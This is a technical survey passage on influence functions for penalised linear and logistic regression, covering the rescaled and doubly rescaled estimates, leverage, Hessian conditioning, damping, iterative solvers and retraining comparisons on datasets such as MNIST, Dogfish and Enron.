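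Cross-validation uses the prediction for the removed example, while data attribution usually measures the effect on some other example. Cong and Liu (2026), in *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out*, extend the guarantee to new test points. They bound the error in the predicted score by a constant divided by $\sqrt p$, simultaneously for all $n$ removals. The constant contains the inverse cube and higher inverse powers of the smallest curvature guaranteed by the analysis, so it grows quickly as the ridge penalty weakens.

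That bound is tight enough for Cong and Liu's purpose, which was to construct prediction intervals. It is too loose to establish a small relative error for influence, because removing one example changes a new prediction by an amount that is itself only of order $1/\sqrt p$ when $n$ and $p$ are comparable. The result of Zou and colleagues has an error of order $1/n$, which is small enough for attribution.

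More recent theory covers nonsmooth penalties. In *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine a ridge term with a penalty that sets whole blocks of weights to zero. A common shortcut assumes that removing an example leaves the set of nonzero blocks unchanged, which is often false. Lin, Liu and colleagues prove that this assumption shifts the cross-validation estimate by about $1/\sqrt n$ on average, up to logarithmic factors, which is no larger than the estimate's ordinary statistical error.

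### The rescaled influence estimate

The Newton estimate for a group requires a new inverse for each group. Rubinstein and Hopkins instead compute the Newton estimate for each example on its own and add the results. For a linear model, the estimated change in the weights is

$$\sum_{i\in W}\frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i},\qquad g_i=\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Like ordinary influence, the corrected estimate requires fitting the model once and inverting the Hessian once. Multiplying the inverse by each example's feature vector $x_i$ gives $H^{-1}x_i$, which is used to compute both the influence estimate, since the gradient is a multiple of $x_i$, and the leverage $h_i$. Dividing by $1-h_i$ therefore adds little computation. In Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments, the extra running time was negligible.

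The rescaled estimate for a group is still a sum over its members, at least for changes in the weights and for quantities that are linear in them. Unlike with the Newton estimate, we can therefore compute one number per example, then estimate the effect of any group by adding its members' numbers, or find the group of size $k$ with the largest estimated effect by taking the top $k$ examples.

In ridge regression, the ordinary influence estimate in effect sets the group leverage matrix $M$ to zero. The rescaled estimate keeps the leverages on the diagonal of $M$ and drops only the cross-leverages.

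Theorem 3.1 of Rubinstein and Hopkins bounds the cost of dropping them. It assumes that each example's loss is convex and that four further conditions hold:

- Every leverage is at most $1-1/C_R$, so no rescaling factor exceeds $C_R$.
- Every gradient satisfies $\|H^{-1/2}g_i\|\le C_\ell$, which limits how hard a single example can push on the weights.
- Different examples interact weakly. With $H_i=\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)$, every cross-leverage is at most $\delta$, and $\|H_i^{1/2}H^{-1}g_j\|\le\varepsilon$ for every pair $i\ne j$.
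- The quantity of interest, $f$, does not depend too heavily on any one example's direction: $\|H_i^{1/2}H^{-1}\nabla f\|\le\eta$.

For any group of $k\le 1/(2\delta C_R)$ examples, the rescaled and Newton estimates of the first-order change in $f$ then differ by at most

$$k^2\,\eta\,(1+2C_R)\,(\varepsilon+C_RC_\ell\,\delta).$$

If the examples do not interact, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are zero and the two estimates agree exactly, however high the individual leverages are. The rescaled estimate therefore relies less on the penalty for its accuracy. Ordinary influence is accurate only if leverage is close to 0, whereas the theorem requires only that leverage stay away from 1.

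Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse least squares with no penalty on random Gaussian features, when $n$ exceeds $d$ by a constant factor. They find that the gap is about $k\sqrt d/n$ of the largest effect that removing $k$ examples can have, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 features, this gives about 10% for 20 removals. Ordinary influence underestimates the effect of a single removal by about 25%, because the average leverage is $d/n$.

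The theorem compares the rescaled estimate only with the Newton estimate. This is enough for ridge regression, where the Newton estimate is exact, but in logistic regression the error from changing curvature remains.

With more features than examples, some penalty is still necessary. Without one, the ridge leverages normally all equal 1 and the correction divides by zero. With a weak penalty, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the leverage. For example, it doubles if the true leverage is 0.99 and the computed one is 0.995.

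### A second factor for large random removals

Each term of the rescaled estimate is computed as if its example were the only one removed. But removing a random tenth of the data reduces the data's curvature by about a tenth in every direction, even if each example's leverage is tiny. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) therefore multiply the whole estimate by $n/(n-k)$ and call the result the doubly rescaled influence function. The extra factor is the same for every member of the group, so the estimate remains easy to compute for any group.

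The theory covers logistic regression on Gaussian features, with $k$ removed examples and $d$ features, both far below $\sqrt n$. For random groups with $k$ greater than $d$, the doubly rescaled estimate is about as close to the Newton estimate as the Newton estimate is to retraining, while the singly rescaled estimate is substantially further from the Newton estimate. For the worst possible groups, the bounds for the two rescaled estimates are the same.

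The second factor also improved the estimates in a simulation with 65,536 examples and 512 features, which the theorem does not cover, and in a test on film reviews. In both, the Newton and doubly rescaled estimates were much closer to the results of retraining than the other two, especially for large removals.

The proofs assume $\lambda=0$. With a penalty, the right correction factor depends on how the penalty changes when examples are removed. Suppose a ridge regression has 1,000 examples, each with a single feature equal to 1, and we remove 250 of them. The table gives the fraction of the true weight change that each estimate captures when the total penalty stays fixed.

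| $\lambda$ | Influence | Rescaled | Doubly rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 117% |

The first correction has almost no effect here, because no single example has a leverage above 0.1%. The second is right without a penalty but too strong at $\lambda=1000$, where half of the curvature comes from the penalty, which removing examples does not reduce. If the penalty per example stays fixed instead, the total penalty also falls by a quarter, and the second correction is right at any penalty strength, provided that the gradients include the penalty term.

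### When removed examples interact

The second factor corrects for a loss of curvature that is equal in every direction. Removing a cluster of similar examples reduces curvature in one direction, and neither factor accounts for this. When nine of the ten identical examples in the previous section are removed with no penalty, the rescaled estimate is only 11% of the true change. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the second factor would raise that estimate by less than 1%.

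The conditions of Theorem 3.1 exclude this case. Identical examples have a cross-leverage equal to their leverage, so without a penalty $\delta$ is 0.1 and the theorem covers groups of at most four. A penalty of $\lambda=10$ halves the cross-leverage, which is just enough to cover all nine, but the guarantee is still weak. If these ten examples were the whole dataset, the bound on the gap would be 0.43, nearly as large as the true change in the weight, 0.45. The rescaled estimate captures 58% of that change, and reaches 92% only with a penalty of 90. For clusters, the penalty therefore affects the accuracy of the rescaled estimate almost as much as that of the ordinary one.

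Rescaling can also make an estimate worse. In the earlier case of two examples with leverage 0.3 and cross-leverage 0.25, suppose first that the residuals are equal. Influence then captures 45% of the change in the weights from removing both examples, and rescaling raises this to 64%. If the residuals are instead equal in size but opposite in sign, influence captures 95% of the change, and the rescaled estimate overshoots it by 36%.

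## Hessian conditioning, approximate solvers and damping

A stronger L2 penalty brings the influence estimate closer to the result of retraining, because the removed examples then account for a smaller share of the curvature in each direction. It also makes the estimate easier to compute, because it lowers the Hessian's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Many researchers damp the Hessian, adding a constant to its diagonal when they compute the estimate. Damping enters the formula in the same way as the penalty, but it changes only the estimate, not the trained model.

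### Changing the units of a feature

Take least squares without a penalty, so that $A=X^\top X$, and replace the features $X$ with $XB$, where $B$ is any invertible matrix. If $B$ is diagonal, this only changes the units of the features. The Hessian becomes $B^\top AB$, an example's feature vector becomes $B^\top x$, and its leverage is

$$x^\top B\,(B^\top AB)^{-1}B^\top x=x^\top A^{-1}x .$$

The factors of $B$ cancel, so the leverages, the predictions, the effects of retraining on the predictions, and the influence estimates of those effects all stay the same. But the condition number can change enormously. For example, two perpendicular features with curvature 100 each give a condition number of 1, and recording one of them in millimetres instead of metres raises it to a million.

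A low condition number doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. If a dataset has exactly two examples of unit length in each of several perpendicular directions, the condition number is 1 but every example has a leverage of 50%.

With a penalty, units matter because the penalty acts on the weights. Multiplying a feature by 100 lets the model make the same predictions with a weight 100 times smaller, so the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times smaller. Suppose two orthogonal features are measured in metres and each equals 1 in ten examples, with $\lambda=10$. The table shows the effect of changing only the first feature's units.

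| Units of the first feature | Leverage of its examples | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| Centimetres | 10% | 5,000 |
| Metres | 5% | 1 |
| Kilometres | 0.00001% | 2 |

Changing the feature's units to either centimetres or kilometres raises the condition number, but the change to centimetres doubles the error of the influence estimate, while the change to kilometres removes nearly all of it. Using kilometres also shrinks the feature's contribution to the predictions to almost nothing. Standardising the features before fitting avoids this dependence on units.

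*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measures errors in a Hessian-weighted norm, which doesn't depend on the units of the features. Its bound on the sampling error of an influence estimate still depends on those units, because it contains the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue. Bounds on the difference between influence estimates and retraining often contain this eigenvalue too, although Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the penalties used in practice are usually too small to make such bounds informative.

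### Solving for the estimate

The influence estimate requires the vector $v=H^{-1}\nabla f$, which is found by solving $Hv=\nabla f$. The same solution works for every training example, because each example's estimate is the product of $v$ with its gradient. For $n$ examples and $d$ features, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $nd^2+d^3$ operations. That is manageable for a few thousand features, and Heo and colleagues inverted the Hessian exactly for their logistic regressions. In double precision, a direct solve loses only about five of its sixteen digits when the condition number is 50,000.

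Larger problems need iterative solvers, which only ever multiply the Hessian by vectors. Their speed depends on the condition number. If the data's curvature has largest eigenvalue $\sigma_{\max}$ and smallest eigenvalue $\sigma_{\min}$, the condition number is

$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_{\max}+\lambda}{\sigma_{\min}+\lambda}.$$

The penalty hardly changes the numerator until it is comparable to $\sigma_{\max}$, but it can multiply a small denominator many times over.

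The conjugate gradient method treats the system as the minimisation of $\tfrac12v^\top Hv-v^\top\nabla f$. Each step moves in a new direction, chosen so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier steps. In exact arithmetic the method finishes after at most $d$ steps. Before that, the error after $t$ steps, in the Hessian-weighted norm, is at most

$$2\left(\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}\right)^{t}$$

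times the starting error. The number of steps therefore grows with the square root of the condition number. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) gives the corresponding rate for a system with the squared Hessian. Squaring the Hessian squares its condition number, so the steps then grow with $\kappa$ itself.

Koh and Liang also used a stochastic method called LiSSA, which Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan developed. Its underlying recursion is

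$$v_j=\nabla f+\Big(I-\frac{H}{c}\Big)v_{j-1},\qquad v_0=\nabla f,$$

where the constant $c$ is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of $H$. As $j$ grows, $v_j/c$ approaches $H^{-1}\nabla f$. In a direction with total curvature $a$, it has reached a fraction $1-(1-a/c)^{j+1}$ of the answer after $j$ steps, so flat directions take longest.

The next table uses $\sigma_{\max}=1000$ and $\sigma_{\min}=0.01$. It gives the number of conjugate gradient steps that guarantees an error of at most 1%, and the number of steps the recursion needs to reach 99% of the answer in the flattest direction when $c$ equals the largest eigenvalue.

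| $\lambda$ | Condition number | Conjugate gradient steps | Recursion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 593 | 230,000 |
| 1 | 991 | 84 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 11 | 9 | 48 |

These figures are for the full Hessian. LiSSA saves time by using the Hessian of one random example at each step, scaled up to stand for the whole dataset. This adds noise, and $c$ must then be large enough for the example with the highest curvature. That can make $c$ much larger than the largest eigenvalue of $H$ and slow the recursion further. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) notes that the scaling constant needs tuning, along with a damping term.

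Fisher and colleagues show that LiSSA is stochastic gradient descent on the same quadratic problem. They also compare how many products with a single example's Hessian several solvers need. Ignoring constants and logarithms, conjugate gradients needs $n\sqrt\kappa$. Stochastic methods that use occasional full passes to cancel the sampling noise need $n+\kappa$, or $n+\sqrt{n\kappa}$ with acceleration. Their $\kappa$ has the largest curvature of any single example in the numerator. With 10,000 examples and a $\kappa$ of 50,000, the three counts are about 2.2 million, 60,000 and 32,000. At a $\kappa$ of 11 they are about 33,000, 10,000 and 10,000, so the choice of solver matters much less when the penalty is strong.

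Another option is to keep only the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. This works well when the eigenvalues fall quickly, but it sets the estimate to zero in the flat directions, where removing an example can move the weights most.

A test by Koh and Liang shows that a rough solve can be good enough. They fitted a logistic regression with 7,840 weights to 55,000 images of handwritten digits, with a penalty of 0.01 per example. Estimates from conjugate gradients run to an exact solution closely matched retraining for the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on one misclassified test image. The stochastic solver was also accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 steps, which drew fewer samples in total than there were training images. Estimates from a single repeat were noisier but still identified the most influential images. However, the penalty was moderately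 strong, and a test on the most influential images gives little information about errors in small effects.

### Optimisation error that looks like influence error

If the recursion in the example above stops after 5,000 steps, it recovers 99% of the answer in the flattest direction at $\lambda=1$, but only about 10% at $\lambda=0.01$. The resulting estimate is too small in the directions that the data constrain least, where high leverage often also makes it too small. If raising the penalty improves the estimates, either error could have shrunk. Conjugate gradients that start from zero and stop early have a similar bias, and always give an estimate of the self-loss below its fully solved value.

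Retraining has the same problem. Gradient descent from the old weights with step size $1/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$ covers only about 10% of the distance in the flattest direction after 5,000 steps at $\lambda=0.01$. The measured effect is then too small, so a correct influence estimate looks too large. If the solver and the retraining both stop early, they can agree closely because each has done little more than add up the same gradient several thousand times. This agreement is not evidence that the linear approximation is accurate.

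The original fit may be unfinished too. The influence formula assumes that the gradient of the training objective is zero at the fitted weights. If it isn't, further training moves the weights even when no example is removed. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that this movement is a nuisance unrelated to the removed example. A simple check is to run the retraining procedure with nothing removed, so that any change in the weights is optimisation error.

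A stronger penalty makes the objective easier to optimise but shrinks the weight changes that retraining is meant to measure. If training stops once the objective is within $10^{-6}$ of its minimum, the weight in a direction with total curvature $a$ can still be wrong by $\sqrt{2\times10^{-6}/a}$. Removing a low-leverage example with gradient 0.1 in that direction moves the weight by about $0.1/a$. In the flattest direction of the earlier example, the possible error is 0.2% of this effect at $\lambda=0.01$, 14% at $\lambda=100$ and 141% at $\lambda=10{,}000$. An error of 141% would make the comparison with retraining meaningless, although the influence estimate itself might be almost perfect.

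A stopping rule based on the gradient avoids this. If the gradient left at stopping is at most 1% of the removed example's gradient in that direction, the error is at most about 1% of the effect at any penalty strength, because the error and the effect are both gradients divided by the same curvature.

Large datasets also make the effect of removing one example tiny. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, note that one example has a weight of about 0.007 in a dataset of 150 flowers but only 0.00002 in a standard set of digit images. They suggest that a first-order estimate may lack the resolution for such small effects and that higher-order terms could help. This seems the wrong remedy for linear models, because the first-order estimate improves as each example's share of the curvature shrinks, while the retraining it has to match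 becomes less precise.

### Damping and the trained penalty

Damping replaces $H$ with $H+\delta I$ in the influence estimate, where $\delta$ is a positive constant. In a direction where the data's curvature is $s$, the total curvature rises from $s+\lambda$ to $s+\lambda+\delta$, so damping multiplies the estimate by

$$\frac{s+\lambda}{s+\lambda+\delta}.$$

This factor is always below 1. The next table gives its value for $\delta=1$ in the flattest and steepest directions of the earlier example.

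| $\lambda$ | Flattest direction ($s=0.01$) | Steepest direction ($s=1000$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.9% |

If the solve is otherwise exact, damping adds a bias. In ridge regression, the influence estimate for a single example is already too small, and damping shrinks it further in that example's direction. Damping adds curvature to the Hessian, but correcting the estimate requires subtracting it.

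The ten identical examples from the section on groups show that the penalty and damping affect influence estimates differently. When nine of the examples are removed, the influence estimate is 55% of the true change with a penalty of 10, and 91% if the penalty is raised to 90 and the model is refitted. Keeping the penalty at 10 and adding damping of 80 gives the same total curvature as the penalty of 90, but the true change stays at −0.450 while the estimate shrinks to −0.050, or 11% of the true change.

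Koh and Liang describe damping as corresponding to L2 regularisation. Bae and colleagues make the comparison more exact. The damped estimate is the first-order answer to what would happen if the removed examples left and the new weights also paid a penalty of

$$\frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2 .$$

The damping term pulls the weights towards their values before the removal, rather than towards zero as the ridge penalty does. Its gradient is zero at those original values, so it doesn't change the original fit, but it penalises any movement away from them. Bae and colleagues call the resulting difference from ordinary retraining the proximity gap.

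Damping also lowers the condition number, so iterative solvers converge faster, but to the damped solution. With conjugate gradients, damping can't make up for stopping early. The damped and undamped versions search the same set of candidate solutions in a given number of steps, and the undamped version returns the candidate closest to $H^{-1}\nabla f$ in the Hessian-weighted norm. This assumes exact arithmetic, a start from zero and a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues, which any positive penalty guarantees for a convex loss. Damping is more useful for stochastic solvers, where it can suppress sampling noise but introduces some bias.

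Very heavy damping removes the Hessian's effect, leaving an estimate proportional to the dot product of the test and training loss gradients. Koh and Liang tried this product on a logistic regression that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7. Because pixel values are never negative, the product classed every training image with the test image's label as helpful and every other image as harmful, but many images with the same label were actually harmful. A very strong L2 penalty used in training also reduces the estimate to this product, but in that case the product is right because the effect of retraining reduces to it too.

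Comparing damping values between papers requires checking whether each uses a summed or an average loss. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) warns that the equivalent damping for a summed loss is larger by a factor of the dataset size. With 55,000 examples, damping of 0.01 on the average loss is equivalent to 550 on the summed loss. If the model was also trained with a penalty of 0.01 per example, this damping halves the influence estimate in the flattest directions.

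### Choosing the damping without retraining

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines how sensitive attribution methods are to settings such as damping. Wang, Deng and colleagues call damping the "regularisation term" and write it as $\lambda$, the symbol that Koh and colleagues use for the penalty applied in training. They measure attribution quality by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. Tuning the damping by this measure can require retraining hundreds of models, which influence functions are meant to avoid.

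Their alternative needs only the model trained on all the data. It replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix $F$, the average over training examples of each loss gradient multiplied by its own transpose. For a test example, define

$$t_k=\nabla f^\top(F+\delta I)^{-k}F\,\nabla f,\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}} .$$

The indicator $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when the damping is so strong that the inverse scales all directions almost equally, and it is small when a few flat directions dominate the inverse. The rule is to average $\xi$ over some test examples and choose the damping that brings the average closest to 0.5. This threshold is empirical, but 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well because $\xi$ changes sharply with the damping in that range.

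The linear-model tests used logistic regression on handwritten digits, once with full gradients and once with gradients randomly projected to 512 dimensions. Across these and four neural-network set-ups, the rule usually did much better than no damping and often came close to the best value. Choosing a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues of $F$ did not work consistently.

Wang and colleagues also prove, under assumptions that they say do not always strictly hold, that a little damping improves a related correlation. This is consistent with the bias calculated above, because correlation ignores an overall loss of scale and $F$ can be a poor substitute for the Hessian. If a logistic model gives an example's label a probability of 0.99, the example's weight is 0.0099 in the Hessian but only 0.0001 in $F$. Damping can partly compensate for the curvature that $F$ misses. If the curvature matrix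 leaves out a penalty used in training, adding $\lambda$ back corrects the omission, even if the software option is called damping. Neither reason for damping applies to a linear model whose exact Hessian already includes the penalty.

For neural networks, damping is often unavoidable because the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reports that conjugate gradients gave correlations around zero for this reason, and that a related solver that does not require positive eigenvalues fixed the problem. In one test by Wang and colleagues, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score of influence estimates computed with conjugate gradients. Heo and colleagues (2026) varied damping from 0.005 to 0.1 on small image classifiers. The rank correlations of ordinary influence estimates shifted somewhat, while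 those of their interaction-aware estimates hardly moved. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation and solver error were usually at least ten times smaller than the gaps due to damping, unfinished training and the starting point of retraining.

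## Tests on image and text classifiers

High leverage makes influence estimates too small, and a stronger penalty should reduce the error. Researchers check this on real data by fitting a classifier, removing some training examples, refitting it, and comparing the actual change with the estimated change. The main tests on linear models use logistic regression, fitted to raw inputs such as pixels and word counts or to the frozen features of a neural network.

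### Single images from MNIST

Koh and Liang ran an early test of this kind in 2017 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. As described in the previous section, their estimates for the 500 most influential training images closely matched the results of retraining. The test image was an arbitrary misclassified digit, and they report that the match held more broadly.

The conditions favoured influence functions because the leverages were low. The model had 7,840 weights and 55,000 training images, so the leverages could average at most 0.14 per image even without a penalty. The penalty of 0.01 per example lowered them further, and was about ten times as strong as the one cross-validation selected for the same dataset two years later.

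In another experiment in the same paper, Koh and Liang trained a linear support vector machine to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, again with a penalty of 0.01 per example. Its hinge loss is zero when the score for the correct label is above 1, and rises in a straight line as the score falls below 1. Because straight lines have no curvature, the Hessian contained only the penalty and didn't reflect how the other training images limit the effect of a removal. The estimates for the 100 most influential images were considerably too large. When Koh and Liang smoothed the corner of the loss before computing the estimates, their correlation with the retraining results was 0.95.

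A much stronger penalty would also have solved the problem. If it kept every score below 1, all the examples would lie on the sloping part of the loss. The objective would then be exactly quadratic around the fit, and even the unsmoothed estimate would be exact with $\lambda$ held fixed.

### Groups of up to a quarter of the data

Removing one of 55,000 images is close to the infinitesimal change that an influence function describes. Koh and colleagues tested much larger removals on the datasets below. The average leverage is at most the number of weights per example.

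| Dataset | Task | Examples | Features | Weights per example | Penalty per example ($\lambda/n$) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 0.006 | 0.00022 | 68.2% |
| Enron | Detect spam email | 4,137 | 3,289 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | Tell photos of dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 | 0.022 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Recognise digits | 55,000 | 784 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 92.1% |
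| CDR | Detect claims that a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 67.4% |
| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | 600 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 50.4% |

Koh and colleagues used cross-validation to choose each dataset's penalty per example from ten values between 0.0001 and 0.1. CDR and MultiNLI received the weakest of these, so their models might have predicted better with an even weaker penalty. Dogfish, the only dataset with more features than examples, received a per-example penalty more than 200 times as strong. The total penalty $\lambda$ is still about 39 for both Dogfish and MultiNLI, because MultiNLI has so many more examples.

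For every dataset except MultiNLI, which was too large to refit so often, the next step was to build groups that would make the influence estimates as inaccurate as possible. Random groups are an easy test, since removing them tends to leave the model much as it was. Koh and colleagues therefore wanted groups whose members resemble each other or push the model in the same direction. They took 100 sizes, evenly spaced from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and built a group of each size in five ways:

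- examples with similar values of one randomly chosen feature
- examples from one cluster in feature space
- examples from one cluster of loss gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole dataset

That makes 500 groups. Koh and colleagues chose the other 1,200 using influence estimates. For each of six test examples (three random and three with the highest loss), they built 100 groups from the training examples with the most positive estimated effects on that test example's loss and 100 from those with the most negative. They mixed small groups from the extreme tail with small groups from a wider pool so that group size and average influence would not be too closely correlated. MNIST had slightly fewer groups in total because no digit makes up a quarter of the data.

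They then refitted the model without each group. Across the datasets and the three quantities (test prediction, test loss and self-loss), the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The estimates were usually too small, often by a lot, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The main results used the test example with the highest loss, but test predictions for examples with typical losses gave similar results.

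Newton estimates were far closer to retraining than influence estimates on Enron, Dogfish and CDR, so most of the influence error on those datasets came from not updating the Hessian. Newton estimates were somewhat less close on Diabetes. Koh and colleagues did not compute them for MNIST because each group needs its own matrix inverse.

The exception fits the theory that Rubinstein and Hopkins later developed for Gaussian features. For the worst groups of $k$ examples with $d$ features, they found a Newton error of order $(k^2+kd)/n^2$. When far more examples are removed than there are features, as in the larger Diabetes groups, this error and the gap between the Newton and influence estimates are both of order $k^2/n^2$, so updating the Hessian removes only part of the error. With 90 removals from Dogfish, the gap would be about five times the Newton error. This is only a rough explanation,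 because both cases lie outside the range of the theorem, which also ignores constants and logarithms.

### How demanding the ranking test was

About 70% of the groups came from ranking examples by estimated influence. This probably yields many groups with large effects, but it also guarantees a wide spread of estimates, which tends to raise a correlation. Ranking is also a poor way to find groups whose effects the estimates miss, such as tight clusters that the model fits well. Feature clustering can find such groups, but it produced only 100 of the 1,700 groups.

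A wide range of group sizes can also raise the correlation between estimate and effect. Suppose each group's effect is its size multiplied by a random number between 0.5 and 1, and its estimate is its size multiplied by another, independent random number in the same range. The estimates then contain no information except the group's size, but for sizes from 0.25% to 25%, their Pearson correlation with the effects is still about 0.87.

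This example applies best to the self-loss, which rises whenever a group is removed. For test predictions, an estimate must also get the sign right, and group size does not help with that. The correlations Koh and colleagues found are good evidence that influence can separate groups with large effects from groups with small ones, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish the effects of two groups of the same size.

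### Labelling rules and crowdworkers

Two of the text datasets contain ready-made groups of training examples. One is CDR, whose training labels come from 28 labelling functions, simple rules that people described in ordinary language. Each rule can give only positive labels or only negative ones, and it can abstain. Koh and colleagues grouped the sentences that each rule had labelled and asked how the test loss would change without that rule.

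The estimated effects ranked the rules almost exactly as retraining did, with a Spearman correlation of 1. This may be partly because group size already gave much of the order. Rules that labelled more sentences had larger estimated effects, while the accuracy of a rule's labels made no clear difference. When several rules labelled a sentence, Koh and colleagues gave each rule its own copy and divided the weight equally among the copies. This also made the removals milder, because removing one rule took away only part of the sentence's curvature.

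In MultiNLI, 380 crowdworkers wrote the training examples, and each worker's examples formed a group. Here the Spearman correlations between estimated and actual effects on test loss were lower, between 0.77 and 0.86 across genres. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the worker's influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the data, and had a large negative influence on the model's test performance.

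The estimates may have been just as accurate in size despite the lower correlations. An average worker supplied only about 0.26% of the data, and the model had very few weights per example, so most workers probably supplied little of the curvature in any direction. But many workers may have had nearly equal effects, so small errors could easily rank them in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues did not select these groups for their influence, which makes this test more realistic than the one on constructed groups.

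### A penalty sweep on four datasets

Koh and colleagues also varied the penalty within each of four datasets (Diabetes, Enron, Dogfish and a random tenth of MNIST), because comparisons across datasets cannot separate the effect of the penalty from differences in the data. At each penalty, they fitted the model to all the data, then refitted it without each group. They compared the estimated and actual effects on the prediction for one representative test example, the loss on that example and the self-loss. They left out the test prediction for MNIST because it has ten classes.

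As the penalty increased, the errors fell and the rank correlation generally rose. Koh and colleagues plot these correlations but do not tabulate them, so the sweep is better evidence for the direction of the trend than for any particular threshold. They also report that the correlation and the underestimation both persisted over a wide range of penalties.

Using 5,500 MNIST images, a tenth of the dataset, saved computation but raised the number of weights per image from 0.14 to 1.4. At the same penalty per example, the leverages are therefore likely to be several times higher than on the full dataset, which leaves more error for a stronger penalty to remove. A stronger penalty would probably help less on all 55,000 images than it did on the sample.

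Changing the penalty also changes the model. Koh and colleagues do not report test accuracy alongside the correlations, so readers cannot tell how much predictive power the model loses as the estimates improve. Dogfish would be a good dataset for checking this, because its cross-validated penalty was already fairly strong and its influence estimates were still too small.

Groups chosen by loss gradients or influence estimates also complicate the comparison, because both depend on the fitted weights and therefore on the penalty. If the sweep rebuilt these groups at every penalty, it compared different removals. If it kept the groups from one fit, they may not have been the most influential ones at the other penalties. The paper does not report which it did. A sweep restricted to groups based on features, classes or random draws would avoid this problem and be easier to interpret.

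### The rescaled estimate on frozen features

Rubinstein and Hopkins repeated these comparisons in 2025 with their rescaled estimate, which divides each example's influence estimate by one minus its leverage. They reused Enron and Dogfish and added image, sound and text datasets. In all of the datasets except Enron, the inputs are frozen features from a neural network.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Features per example | Penalty setting | Test accuracy |
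|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 (natural or artificial sounds) | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 | 0.00001 | 83.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 | 0.00001 | 80.9% |
| Cars and trucks | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 | 0.00001 | 92.7% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 | As in Koh and colleagues | 98.3% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 | As in Koh and colleagues | 96.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 40,000 | 512 | 0.013 | 0.00001 | 87.7% |

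The paper does not make clear whether the penalty setting of 0.00001 applies to the average or the summed loss. If it applies to the average loss, it is a tenth of the weakest penalty that Koh and colleagues considered, and if it applies to the summed loss, it is thousands of times weaker still. Either way, the penalty used on the new datasets was almost zero, so any damage from high leverage should be easy to see.

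Rubinstein and Hopkins removed groups of training examples, using 40 group sizes between 0.1% and 5% of the training set for each way of choosing a group. They chose neighbours in a single feature, neighbours in the whole feature space, random examples, and examples with extreme influence estimates. To form a group of $k$ examples with extreme estimates, they sampled at random from the top $2k$, ranked by positive or negative influence on test loss or on test predictions. They trained every model to a very strict stopping rule, so unfinished optimisation is unlikely to have affected the comparison.

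On all five datasets in the main comparison (all those in the table except IMDB), influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removal. The rescaled estimates were much closer to retraining and mostly agreed with the Newton estimates. Dividing by one minus the leverage therefore corrected most of the underestimate, even for groups of neighbouring examples, which might have interacted strongly. Rubinstein and Hopkins single out ESC-50 as a dataset where the rescaled estimates still differed from retraining.

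They measured somewhat different quantities from Koh and colleagues. They added up predicted probabilities and losses over a set of test examples, partly to mix high-loss examples with ordinary ones. They describe the self-loss as the loss on the whole training set, including the removed examples, whereas Koh and colleagues count only the removed examples. For most of their plots, they estimated the new weights, then evaluated the true quantity at those weights. Using a linear approximation instead made no major difference, so the advantage of the rescaled estimate does not depend on this choice.

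### Varying the penalty on Dogfish and the sample size on IMDB

Rubinstein and Hopkins also ran their own penalty sweep on Dogfish. Influence estimates of the self-loss were accurate only when the penalty was strong, where they agreed with the rescaled estimates. The rescaled estimates were accurate across the whole range.

This is better evidence about the cause than a sweep of influence estimates alone, because the rescaled estimate serves as a control. The influence and rescaled estimates use the same fitted model, inverse Hessian and retrained models, and differ only by the factor $1/(1-h)$. If the weak penalty had spoiled the influence estimates by making the Hessian hard to invert or the retraining imprecise, the rescaled estimates should have suffered too. The failure of the influence estimates at weak penalties must therefore come largely from leverage.

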